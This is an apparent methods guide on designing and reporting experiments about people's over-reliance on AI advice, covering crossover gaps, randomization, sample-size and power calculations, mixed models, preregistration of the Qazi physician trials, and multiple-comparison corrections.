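In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weakened, bulging arteries, in 20 brain scans. The scans were split into two sets. The radiologists read one set with AI and the other without, then swapped at least four weeks later. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers were certain that these spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of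 30 readings both with and without AI.

Because the same person read the same scan twice, neither the reader's ability nor the scan's difficulty can explain the change. With three conditions, the design would need three sessions with gaps between them, and some busy radiologists would probably drop out.

The right gap depends on how well people remember cases. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, tested 33 radiologists at least a day after they had read ten chest X-rays. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also 20% of new patients. The test used follow-up X-rays of the earlier patients, so the radiologists might have recognized identical images more often.

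Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite research in which 50 days was enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. They also reviewed 68 published experiments in which memory could have affected the results. The median gap between readings was only 14 days, and in 15 of the experiments every reader saw at least one condition in the same position in the order. A gap of at least a month is sensible, but radiologists who have learned to look for evidence against the AI may still do so after they have forgotten the cases.

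Some researchers fix the order of the conditions on purpose. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, physicians worked with AI first and without it three weeks later. The researchers reasoned that any remaining memory of the cases would help the unaided session, so the study was unlikely to exaggerate the benefit of AI. That is true of memory and practice, but boredom in the second session would exaggerate the benefit. A fixed order also leaves the size of the bias unknown, and reversing it for half of the physicians would have taken no extra work.

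### Running the conditions at the same time

If researchers test the unaided group in March and the AI-assisted group in June, the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the advice. A different mix of people may sign up, and some may have heard about an AI failure in the news. Researchers should therefore randomly assign each new participant to one of the conditions. To keep the groups nearly equal in size throughout, they can assign people in small blocks, for example two to each condition in every six arrivals.

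If a hospital cannot switch its AI on and off for each patient, it can alternate between periods with and without it. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the participating centres alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without it, and started about a week apart. With this schedule, gradual changes affect both conditions about equally, which they would not if each centre used AI for six months and then stopped. But doctors know which weeks have AI, and habits from those weeks can carry over into the others.

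### Equalizing expectations

Participants can see whether they are getting AI advice, so researchers can't hide the condition from them as they could in a placebo-controlled drug trial. People who expect AI to help may try harder or feel more confident, regardless of what advice they get.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, although there was no AI. These participants expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. Good puzzle solvers may expect to do well, so this correlation is weak evidence that expectations improve performance.

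Von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. When told that AI was assisting the mouse, the students expected to perform better, but their speed and accuracy did not change. The study was large enough to detect only medium-sized or larger effects, and clicking leaves less room for extra effort than a difficult diagnosis does.

Telling people to expect less is unlikely to help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants had high expectations of a fake AI even when told it would make them perform worse.

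A more promising approach is to conceal what the study compares. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, the doctors knew when the AI was on but not the trial's overall design and aims. Participants in a three-condition study should know before they enrol that they may work without AI, but they don't need to know which condition the researchers hope will perform best. The AI-assisted and counter-argued groups can read the same description of the system, with no hint that the objections are a new safety feature.

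Before the first case, researchers should also ask everyone how well they expect to do. If the two groups with AI have similar expectations, those expectations can't easily explain a difference in their results. People with AI will probably have different expectations from people without it. This is a smaller problem for a hospital, since its doctors would have those expectations too, at least while the system is new.

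### Recruiting and paying participants

Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Online workers are suitable for judging hotel reviews or meals, which needs no training, but they are a poor substitute for radiologists. The aneurysm study suggests that beginners in radiology are too. False alarms strongly influenced the beginners but had almost no effect on the most experienced radiologists, so testing either group alone would have given a misleading result for radiologists as a whole.

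A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to try, but it may be too small to make them read an objection. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), online workers earned about £7.60 an hour plus 5p for each correct decision. Suppose that reading an objection takes 30 seconds and raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. Reading it would then earn an average of 0.1p, or 12p an hour. Even a bonus ten times as large would add only £1.20 an hour. Researchers who want to know what happens when people consider an objection should therefore also require a short reply to it.

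The same base payment can also mean unequal hourly pay across conditions. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) paid everyone £4 to keep the comparison fair. But if one condition takes 30 minutes and another takes 40, £4 is £8 an hour in the first and £6 in the second. Kaur and colleagues found that a few of the researchers whose work they reviewed had timed a pilot before setting the pay. A three-condition study should time each condition in the pilot and pay everyone an amount that is fair for the longest.

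#### Attention checks

Researchers often exclude online participants who fail simple questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. *To Err Is AI!* excluded 90 of its 324 participants for this reason, and *Knowing About Knowing* excluded 65 of 314. Excluding this many people can bias the comparison if the conditions affect who fails. For example, people tired from reading objections may fail a check they would have passed in the unaided group.

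The checks should therefore come before people start work under their condition. Jones and colleagues mixed theirs into the opening questions, before anyone had received advice. One check, which looked like the other questions but was much easier, asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

Researchers should never exclude people for behaviour that the conditions are supposed to change. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* excluded participants who repeatedly agreed with the AI at first and then chose the opposite of its advice, because such switching seemed unreliable. In a condition with a required counter-argument, that rule would remove the people the objections influenced most. The study also excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes, which would remove more people from the quickest condition.

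#### Dropout that differs between conditions

People who leave partway through cause the same problem. In BIT's experiment, the groups that had to use a chatbot lost far more people than the group without one.

Suppose that 30% of participants would score 60% and the rest would score 75%, whichever condition they were in. If nobody leaves the unaided group, it averages 70.5%. If all the weaker participants leave the counter-argument group, it averages 75%, and a counter-argument that has no effect seems to add 4.5 points.

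Researchers can reduce dropout by telling everyone the longest the study could take, and by assigning conditions only after the instructions and practice cases, when the least committed people have already left. If participants also complete a few scored cases before assignment, researchers can check whether those who leave later scored lower than those who stay. The results should include the number of people who leave each condition.

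### How many people are needed

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they are looking for is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent decisions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy requires an n of 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

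That would be 1,090 people if each made one decision. Several decisions by the same person carry less information than decisions by different people, because someone who is right on one case is more likely to be right on the next. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The study needs about 3,160 decisions in each condition, which means about 160 people. Longer sessions reduce that number less and less:

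| Cases per person | People per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 305 |
| 10 | 207 |
| 20 | 158 |
| 40 | 134 |
| 100 | 119 |

However long the session, each condition needs at least 109 people (0.1 × 1,090). The correlation matters just as much. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a study with 20 cases per person needs about 260 people in each condition, so the correlation is worth estimating from a pilot.

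Over-reliance needs a separate calculation because it is measured only on cases where the AI is wrong. To detect a fall from 65% to 55%, researchers need about 370 independent decisions per condition. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each person sees four errors in 20 cases. The factor is then 1.3, so the study needs about 120 people per condition. A three-condition study with 160 people per condition, 480 in total, is therefore large enough for both measures. If a quarter of participants will probably fail the attention checks, researchers would need to recruit 640.

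Some plans need more people:

- To allow for three comparisons, researchers may test each at the 1.7% level instead of 5%, which requires about a third more people.
- In the two-by-two design, detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 320 people in each of the four groups, twice as many per group as a simple difference of 5 points.

A within-person design needs far fewer people. Suppose each person judges 21 cases, seven under each condition. If people differ in ability but all respond to the conditions in the same way, the design needs about 140 people in total, compared with about 470 for a between-person design. The difference is smaller if the conditions affect some people more than others.

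#### Common shortcuts

Many researchers base their sample size on a standard "medium" effect instead of the smallest difference that would matter. *To Err Is AI!*, *Knowing About Knowing* and *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* all used the default effect size in a popular power calculator, and needed 230 to 244 people for four conditions. In the example above, a medium effect between two groups would be about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With 58 people per condition, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is about 40%. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) had about 100 people in each of three conditions, which would raise the chance of detecting that difference to about 60%.

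Another shortcut is to count every decision as if it came from a different person. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) divided the required number of responses by three because each participant gave three, and arrived at a minimum of 164 people. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's responses, the minimum should have been about 197. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 208 readings and collected 360, but these came from only nine readers and 20 scans. Kim and colleagues therefore learned much less about radiologists in general than they would have from 360 independent readings.

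### Why more people can't make up for too few cases

Suppose a study shows everyone the same four wrong answers. Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of how a counter-argument affects those four, but the researchers want to know about wrong answers in general, and four is a small sample. An unusually good objection to one of them could skew the result, however many people take part. The forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues had the same weakness, with 991 participants but only six questions.

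Showing every case in every condition cancels out differences in difficulty, but not differences in how well the counter-argument works from case to case. Let τ be the standard deviation of its effect across wrong answers, K the number of different wrong answers in the study, N the number of people per condition and m the number of wrong answers each person sees. If p is the average rate of over-reliance, the estimated effect has a standard error of roughly

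√{τ² / K + 2p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (N × m)}.

More people reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose objections reduce over-reliance by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points from case to case. Each person sees four wrong answers:

| People per condition | Different wrong answers in the study | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 26% |
| 120 | 24 | 56% |
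| 120 | 40 | 64% |
| 200 | 40 | 78% |

The earlier figure of 120 people gives 80% power only if the objections work equally well on every case. If their effect varies, 880 more people per condition add 4 percentage points of power, while adding 36 wrong answers to the original four adds 42. Even with unlimited participants, the study would need at least 18 different wrong answers to reach 80%. The true power with four is lower than calculated, because four cases are too few to estimate reliably how much the effect varies from case to case.

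Judd and colleagues show that this upper limit on power is general and surprises many researchers. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge.

#### Treating cases as a sample

Participants don't all have to see the same cases. If 30 people judge 15 cases each, the study can use the same 15 cases for everyone or up to 450 different ones. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same number of decisions, giving each person different cases always provides more statistical power. As a compromise, they suggest dividing the 30 people into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 cases, for 45 in total. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read a different set of 30 prostate scans, 480 in total.

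Researchers could build a pool of 200 cases, each with a prepared counter-argument. An AI that is right 80% of the time would make about 40 errors on them. Each participant would get 16 cases with right advice and four with wrong advice, drawn at random. Most of the work is in preparing and checking the 200 counter-arguments. Researchers who plant the errors themselves need fewer cases, because they can write wrong advice for any case.

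The analysis also has to treat cases as a sample. A mixed model does this by estimating how much people and cases vary. For a between-person study, the model is

log-odds of a right answer = average + condition + person + case + case × condition.

The person term represents ability and the case term difficulty. The last term represents how much the effect of the condition varies from case to case, which is τ in the formula above, though on a different scale. In R, a free statistics program, the lme4 package fits this model with

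`glmer(correct ~ condition + (1 | person) + (condition | case), family = binomial)`.

In a within-person study, researchers replace `(1 | person)` with `(condition | person)` because the conditions may also affect some people more than others. If they instead calculate one average per person and compare the averages, they ignore the variation between cases. Judd and colleagues warn that this can raise the false positive rate far above the intended 5%.

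For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a repeat study use new cases as well as new people, and often more cases than the original. If an effect depended on something peculiar to the original four wrong answers, a second study that reused them would probably still find it.

### When to simulate power

The formulas work well for comparing average accuracy between large groups that see many cases. They are less reliable for within-person designs, for small samples of cases and for measures that count only some decisions. Relative AI reliance, for example, uses only cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, so researchers can't know in advance how many cases each person will contribute.

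In these situations, researchers can simulate the study. They choose plausible values for the accuracy in each condition and for the variation between people and between cases. They then generate data for the planned number of people and cases, allowing for expected dropout, and run the planned analysis. If they repeat this 1,000 times, the share of runs with a significant result is the estimated power, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points when the power is near 80%. Researchers can change the number of people or cases to find the cheapest design that reaches the target power.

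Researchers should also run the simulation with no difference between the conditions. About 5% of the repetitions should then give a significant result. If 15% do, the analysis is wrong, and a larger sample won't fix it.

Jones and colleagues estimated from a simulation based on pilot data that 120 participants would be enough for their first experiment. They recruited 140 and kept 123 after exclusions. A small pilot is useful for estimating how much people and cases vary, but it gives only a rough idea of the effect. If the pilot finds a 15-point effect when the true one is 5 points, a study planned around 15 will be far too small. It is safer to simulate the smallest effect that would change a decision, such as the gain in accuracy that would persuade a hospital to require counter-arguments.

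## Preregistering, analysing and reporting the study

A study with three conditions gives researchers many chances to find a favourable result. Three comparisons on four measures make 12 tests. If neither the AI nor the counter-argument had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers who preregister the study can still run all 12 tests, but readers can see which one the researchers chose beforehand.

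### What the registration has to fix

The registration should name one primary comparison, one primary outcome and the cases that count towards it. The registry entry for the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is unclear about which cases count. Its stated aim is to improve scores on cases "that include deliberately flawed LLM recommendations", which could mean the three cases with errors or all six. The difference matters because a traffic-light warning could easily improve scores on the three cases with errors and have no effect on scores for the other three, or lower them.

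Researchers should also register whether the test is one-sided, meaning it tests for an effect in only one direction. *OSF Pre-Registration Form* (Agha, 2026) specifies a single one-sided comparison for a study of language models and medical literature. A test of counter-arguments should be two-sided, because they can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

The cases, the AI's advice, the objections, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the model belong in one stored file. Researchers who can't publish the answers yet can register the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Qazi and colleagues described much of this in their entry. They wrote that everyone will see the same stored recommendations, and they named the three models whose average confidence sets the colour of the traffic light. One of them, GPT-5.1, also wrote the recommendations.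 The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, green at 100% and orange in between.

Researchers also have to set the share of wrong advice in advance, because it can determine whether objections seem to help or harm. They have to define the rules for excluding participants just as precisely. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of the 140 students in their first experiment: 14 failed an attention check, one admitted using outside sources, and two took less than five seconds per question on average. If researchers write such rules after seeing the data, they can choose the cut-off that gives the best result.

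The stopping rule sets when recruitment ends and whether anyone may look at the results before then. The registration should also specify how the analysis will treat people who ignore the AI or skip the objection. The Edinburgh Clinical Trials Unit's *Additional Guidance on the Contents of a Statistical Analysis Plan (SAP)* (2026) likewise calls for a statement of how non-compliance will affect the analysis.

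### A model registration

In this invented study, participants decide which of two similar bird species a photograph shows. The objection argues against the AI's answer.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Primary comparison | Counter-argued against AI-assisted, two-sided test at 5% |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of right final answers over all 20 photographs |
| Secondary tests | AI-assisted against unaided; counter-argued against unaided; over-reliance; under-reliance; whether the objection's effect on following advice depends on the advice being right. Holm correction across these five |
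| Equivalence margin | 5 percentage points of accuracy |
| Cases | 200 photographs that two experts identified before seeing the AI's answers |
| AI advice and objections | One stored answer and one stored objection per photograph, with the model's exact version, prompts and settings; hash of the file attached |
| Share of errors | The AI is wrong on 40 of the 200 photographs, with no added errors. Each participant sees 16 with right advice and 4 with wrong advice, drawn at random |
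| Protocol | One answer per photograph, with advice and objection on the same screen |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails either of two attention checks, both before assignment |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends when 160 people have started in each condition. Nobody compares the conditions before then |
| People who ignore the AI or skip the objection | They stay in their assigned condition |
| People who leave early | Their completed answers count. A second analysis scores the missing answers as wrong |
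| Changes | A dated amendment gives the reason and says who had seen which data |

### Two registered trials and their reports

Qazi and colleagues registered both of their trials before the first physician took part, so readers can compare the plans with the reports.

| | Wrong against right advice | Traffic-light warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan first public | 30 April 2025 | 9 January 2026 |
| First participant | 20 June 2025 | 17 January 2026 |
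| Physicians planned | 50 | 50 |
| Physicians in the report | 44 | 72 |

In the first trial, the researchers recruited 44 physicians, six short of their target, and changed the registry entry to match after they finished, which is normal. The main outcome has the same name in the plan and the report, but two registries define it differently. The most accurate final diagnosis earns 2 points in *Trust or Verify?*, the entry in the American Economic Association's registry, and 18 in the ClinicalTrials.gov entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces.

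Suppose a physician can earn credit for one supporting and one opposing finding for each of three diagnoses. The final diagnosis then makes up 9% of the score under the first definition (2 of 23 points) and 60% under the second (18 of 30). The choice of definition matters because wrong advice lowered the final-diagnosis score by 18.3 percentage points and the overall score by 14.0 in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. If that overall score used the second definition, the other parts of the score fell by about 7.5 percentage points, and the first definition would have given an overall fall of 8 or 9.

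This calculation is rough, and wrong advice lowers the score under either definition. The heavier weighting already appears in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the entry from when the trial was still recruiting, so the researchers didn't choose it after seeing the final results. But a reader who knew only the first registration would misjudge what the 14 points mean.

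#### From 50 physicians to 72

When the researchers updated the second trial's entry in late March 2026, its target was still 50 physicians (Syfrah, 2026). The trial was then recruiting, and the researchers expected to finish collecting primary outcome data on 1 July and data on all outcomes on 1 August. On 2 June they posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reports on 72 physicians. More than two months after the trial began, therefore, the researchers had not publicly amended the planned sample size, and the report's abstract doesn't explain the increase.

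There may be a harmless reason, such as more physicians signing up than expected. The increase would be a problem if the researchers had looked at the results before deciding to recruit more people. Suppose a team tests the difference after 50 people, stops if it is significant, and otherwise recruits 22 more and tests again. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to nearly 8%. To keep it at 5%, the team would need a p-value below about 0.03 at each test. The trial's p-value was 0.016, so its result would still be significant if the researchers had checked once before the final analysis, but not if they had checked after every few physicians.

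A dated amendment would have settled the matter. In an unrelated trial on the AEA RCT Registry, researchers doubled the planned number of centres receiving nudges from 150 to 300. The registry shows both figures and dates the change to 13 January 2026, before the intervention began. A related ClinicalTrials.gov rule, reprinted in *Human-AI Collaboration Tester (HAICT) Exp. 7* (2025), requires an uploaded protocol to include the amendments that an ethics board has approved up to then. Agha's form goes further and requires a date and a reason for any departure from the plan.

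Medical statisticians sometimes write the detailed analysis plan late in a trial. ECTU's *Statistical Analysis Plans* (2026) allows them to write it at any point until the trial team locks the database, and requires them to explain any difference from the protocol. That works if the statistician can't see which group each result belongs to. In an online experiment, the researchers can usually see every answer as it arrives, so they should finish the plan before recruiting anyone.

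### Reporting every registered hypothesis

Jones and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for their first experiment. They tested each on two measures, whether the participant adopted the advisor's answer and how far the participant's confidence moved towards it. Some hypotheses compared several pairs of conditions, so there were 22 tests. The researchers put all of them in one table with the estimate, the p-value, the number of trials and the verdict. Four rows, slightly reworded, show the range of outcomes:

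| Prediction | Measure | Estimate | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An always-right advisor persuades more than an always-wrong one | Confidence | +30.7 points | <0.001 | Supported |
| An always-right advisor persuades more than a half-right one | Answer adopted | +1.71 log-odds | 0.086 | Marginal |
| Advisors persuade more when arguing for true answers | Confidence | −7.7 points | 0.220 | Not supported |
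| The advantage of arguing for the truth is larger for an always-wrong advisor than for an always-right one | Confidence | −27.8 points | 0.042 | Significant in the opposite direction |

Of the 22 tests, 12 supported the prediction, three were marginal, six gave no support and one was significant in the opposite direction. Without the table, a reader could remember only the successes. The table also lets readers apply their own correction for the number of tests. If all 22 count as one family, only seven of the 12 successes remain significant after the Holm correction (described below). If each of the eight hypotheses is its own family, 11 do. Researchers should therefore register which tests form a family as well as the correction method.

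### Comparing people as assigned

The main analysis should compare all participants by the condition they were randomly assigned to, even if they didn't follow its instructions. Trial researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis, and Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026) recommends it "to preserve the benefits of randomisation".

Leaving out people who never looked at the AI's advice could bias the comparison, even though the advice can't have affected them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group of the first Qazi trial consulted ChatGPT. Although the shares are about equal, the physicians who consulted it in one group could still differ from those who did in the other.

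Suppose each group has 50 careful physicians, who score 90%, and 50 trusting ones, who score 70%, and that the advice has no effect on anyone. In the group with right advice, 35 of each kind consult the AI regularly. In the group with wrong advice, some careful physicians notice an early mistake and stop consulting it, and the regular users are 25 careful and 45 trusting physicians. Regular users then average 80% in the group with right advice and 77% in the group with wrong advice. An analyst who compares only regular users would conclude that wrong advice lowered scores, although it had no effect.

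Dropping people who skipped the objection would bias the comparison in the same way.

Researchers can estimate the effect on those who consulted the AI without breaking the randomization:

effect on those who consult = effect of assignment / share who consult.

For the first Qazi trial, this gives 14.0 / 0.7, or 20 points. The estimate assumes that the errors had no effect on physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT, and that the same physicians would have consulted it in either group. Both assumptions are plausible if people decide whether to look before seeing any advice, but the second fails in the example above.

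### The statistical model

Written out with a term for each comparison, the mixed-effects logistic model for a study where each person works under one condition is:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + aⱼAᵢ + cⱼCᵢ.

Here i is the person and j the case. Aᵢ is 1 for everyone who gets AI advice, with or without an objection, and 0 for unaided participants. Cᵢ is 1 only in the counter-argued condition. With this coding, each comparison has its own term:

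- β₁ is the effect of ordinary advice compared with none.
- β₂ is the effect of adding an objection to the advice.
- β₁ + β₂ is the effect of both together compared with no AI.

The remaining terms are random effects, assumed to come from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The term uᵢ represents differences between people, vⱼ represents differences between cases, and aⱼ and cⱼ represent how the effects of the advice and the objection vary between cases. Log-odds are hard to interpret, so researchers should use the fitted model to predict the average percentage of right answers under each condition and report the differences in percentage points.

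The model needs enough cases to estimate how much they vary. ECTU's rule of thumb for hospitals in a trial is to treat up to five as fixed effects and consider random effects for more. By analogy, a study with four cases can give each case its own fixed term, but its conclusions then apply only to those four. Even in a larger study, Jones and colleagues had to drop the random effect for questions from two of their 22 tests because the data could not identify it, and they marked both in the table. Researchers should state in the registration which term they will drop first if the model can't be fitted. For the study above, aⱼ and cⱼ should be dropped last, because without them the model overstates how certain the results are.

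### A worked example

Suppose the bird study ends with 160 people in each condition and these results:

| | Unaided | AI-assisted | Counter-argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70.0% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Answers that match right advice | 74% | 90% | 87% |
| Answers that match wrong advice | 46% | 60% | 42% |

The figures below are approximations based on these percentages. They assume that one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and that the objections work about equally well on every photograph. The mixed model would give similar results, with wider intervals if the objections' effect varied between photographs.

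Accuracy, the primary outcome, was 1.2 points higher with the objections (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 4.5, p = 0.48), so the study has not shown that objections improve decisions.

#### Correcting for several comparisons

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the five secondary tests would need a p-value of 0.01 or less. The Holm correction protects equally well against false positives but misses fewer real effects. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

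| Secondary test | Result (95% interval) | p | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-argued against unaided | +11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8) | <0.001 | 0.010 |
| Over-reliance, with objections against without | −18 points (−24 to −12) | <0.001 | 0.0125 |
| AI-assisted against unaided | +10.0 points (6.4 to 13.6) | <0.001 | 0.0167 |
| Effect of objections depends on the advice being right | Odds ratio 1.54 (1.06 to 2.24) | 0.023 | 0.025 |
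| Under-reliance, with objections against without | +3 points (0.2 to 5.8) | 0.033 | 0.050 |

All five secondary tests pass, but the last two would have failed under Bonferroni's correction. The correction for multiple tests doesn't include the primary test, so the study as a whole has somewhat more than a 5% chance of a false positive. A stricter plan would count the secondary tests as confirmed only if the primary test succeeded. Because the primary test failed here, that plan would confirm none of them.

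#### Whether the effect depends on the advice being right

Objections should reduce reliance on wrong advice more than reliance on right advice. It may seem natural to test this by asking whether objections raise accuracy more when the advice is wrong. But someone who simply follows the AI less will gain accuracy where it is wrong and lose accuracy where it is right, without judging the advice any better. The outcome should therefore be whether the final answer matches the advice. For the two groups with AI,

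log-odds of matching the advice = γ₀ + γ₁Cᵢ + γ₂Rⱼ + γ₃CᵢRⱼ + random effects,

where Rⱼ is 1 if the advice on case j is right. γ₃ is zero if objections only make people more reluctant to follow advice, and positive if they help people tell right advice from wrong.

In the example, the odds of following right advice fall by 26%, from 9.0 to 6.7, and the odds of following wrong advice fall by 52%, from 1.5 to 0.72. The first odds ratio divided by the second is 1.54, and γ₃ is the logarithm of that, 0.43. The objections improved people's judgment of the advice, but accuracy barely rose because four fifths of the advice was right and people rejected slightly more of that right advice.

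#### Supporting a claim of no difference

To support a claim that objections make no difference to accuracy, researchers need an equivalence test. A p-value of 0.48 isn't enough, because a study that is too small can give the same result. Researchers choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They then run two tests, one of whether the true difference is below the margin and one of whether it is above the negative of the margin. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between those two limits.

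In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 4.0 points. This is within the registered margin of 5 points, so the researchers can say that objections change accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction (p = 0.012). They could not say the change was less than 3 points, because the interval extends past 3. With the same percentages but only 40 people per condition, the interval would run from −4.3 to 6.7, and the study could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

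Comparing people as assigned makes equivalence easier to claim when many of them skip the objection, because the two groups then have nearly the same experience. Researchers who report equivalence should say how many people read the objection, because the remedy depends on whether people ignored the objections or read them and judged no differently.

### Reporting standards

CONSORT 2025, the current version of the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, requires researchers to say where readers can find the registration, protocol, analysis plan, anonymized data and code. It also requires them to report how they chose the sample size and whether they analysed any results early. These last two items would cover the change from 50 physicians to 72.

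CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of AI systems, dates from 2020, so it builds on the previous version of CONSORT. Researchers should use it together with the main checklist. Under the extension, they report the version of the AI, how people supplied its input, the form of its output, how that output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors. SPIRIT 2025 and SPIRIT-AI are the companion checklists for the protocol. TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies that evaluate language models in medicine, is relevant to the AI-alone score. Psychologists have their own general standard, JARS, which Jones and colleagues followed.

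None of these checklists was designed for studies with a required counter-argument. A report on such a study should also include the full text of the counter-arguments, who or what wrote them, and the share of participants who read or answered them.

### Sharing the AI's outputs

Publishing the stored file of cases, advice and objections lets readers check whether the wrong advice was plausible and the objections were any good, which they can't do from average scores alone. For live conversations, readers can check this from the transcripts, once the researchers have removed anything that could identify a participant. Nadkarni and Omar published the exact prompts, analysis plan, code and data from their study of how contextual cues affect clinical AI. Jones and colleagues shared their transcripts, data and code, and disclosed that they had used an AI coding tool to help write the analysis.

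Data-sharing plans can also change. According to the registry entries for both Qazi trials, the researchers will not share individual participants' data, but in the second trial's report they promise to put anonymized data in an open repository when a journal publishes the report. Others could then check the result separately for right and wrong advice.

### When the model is withdrawn

A developer may withdraw the model before the study is published. Jones and colleagues ran their first experiment with a preview version of GPT-4.5 from February 2025, which OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can hold new conversations with it. But the researchers published the exact version name, the settings, the prompt and the transcripts, so readers can still see what the model wrote.

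Stored advice makes this much less of a problem, because another team can show the same text to new participants. For live conversations, a model with openly available weights is safer than a closed one, because researchers can keep a copy. If the developer withdraws a closed model during data collection, the researchers should not switch to its successor without reporting the change. They can stop and analyse the data they have, or register a second phase with the new model and report the two phases separately. Every condition should move to the second phase on the same day.

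Before publishing, researchers should run the current version of the AI model on the same cases and report how often it is right. In the bird study, objections raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points where the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by 3 where the advice was right, so they raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. The study's version was right 80% of the time, so the objections raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points. If the current version is right 90% of the time and people respond to it in the same way, the objections would lower overall accuracy by 0.9 points. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot, but researchers would need a new experiment to find out.
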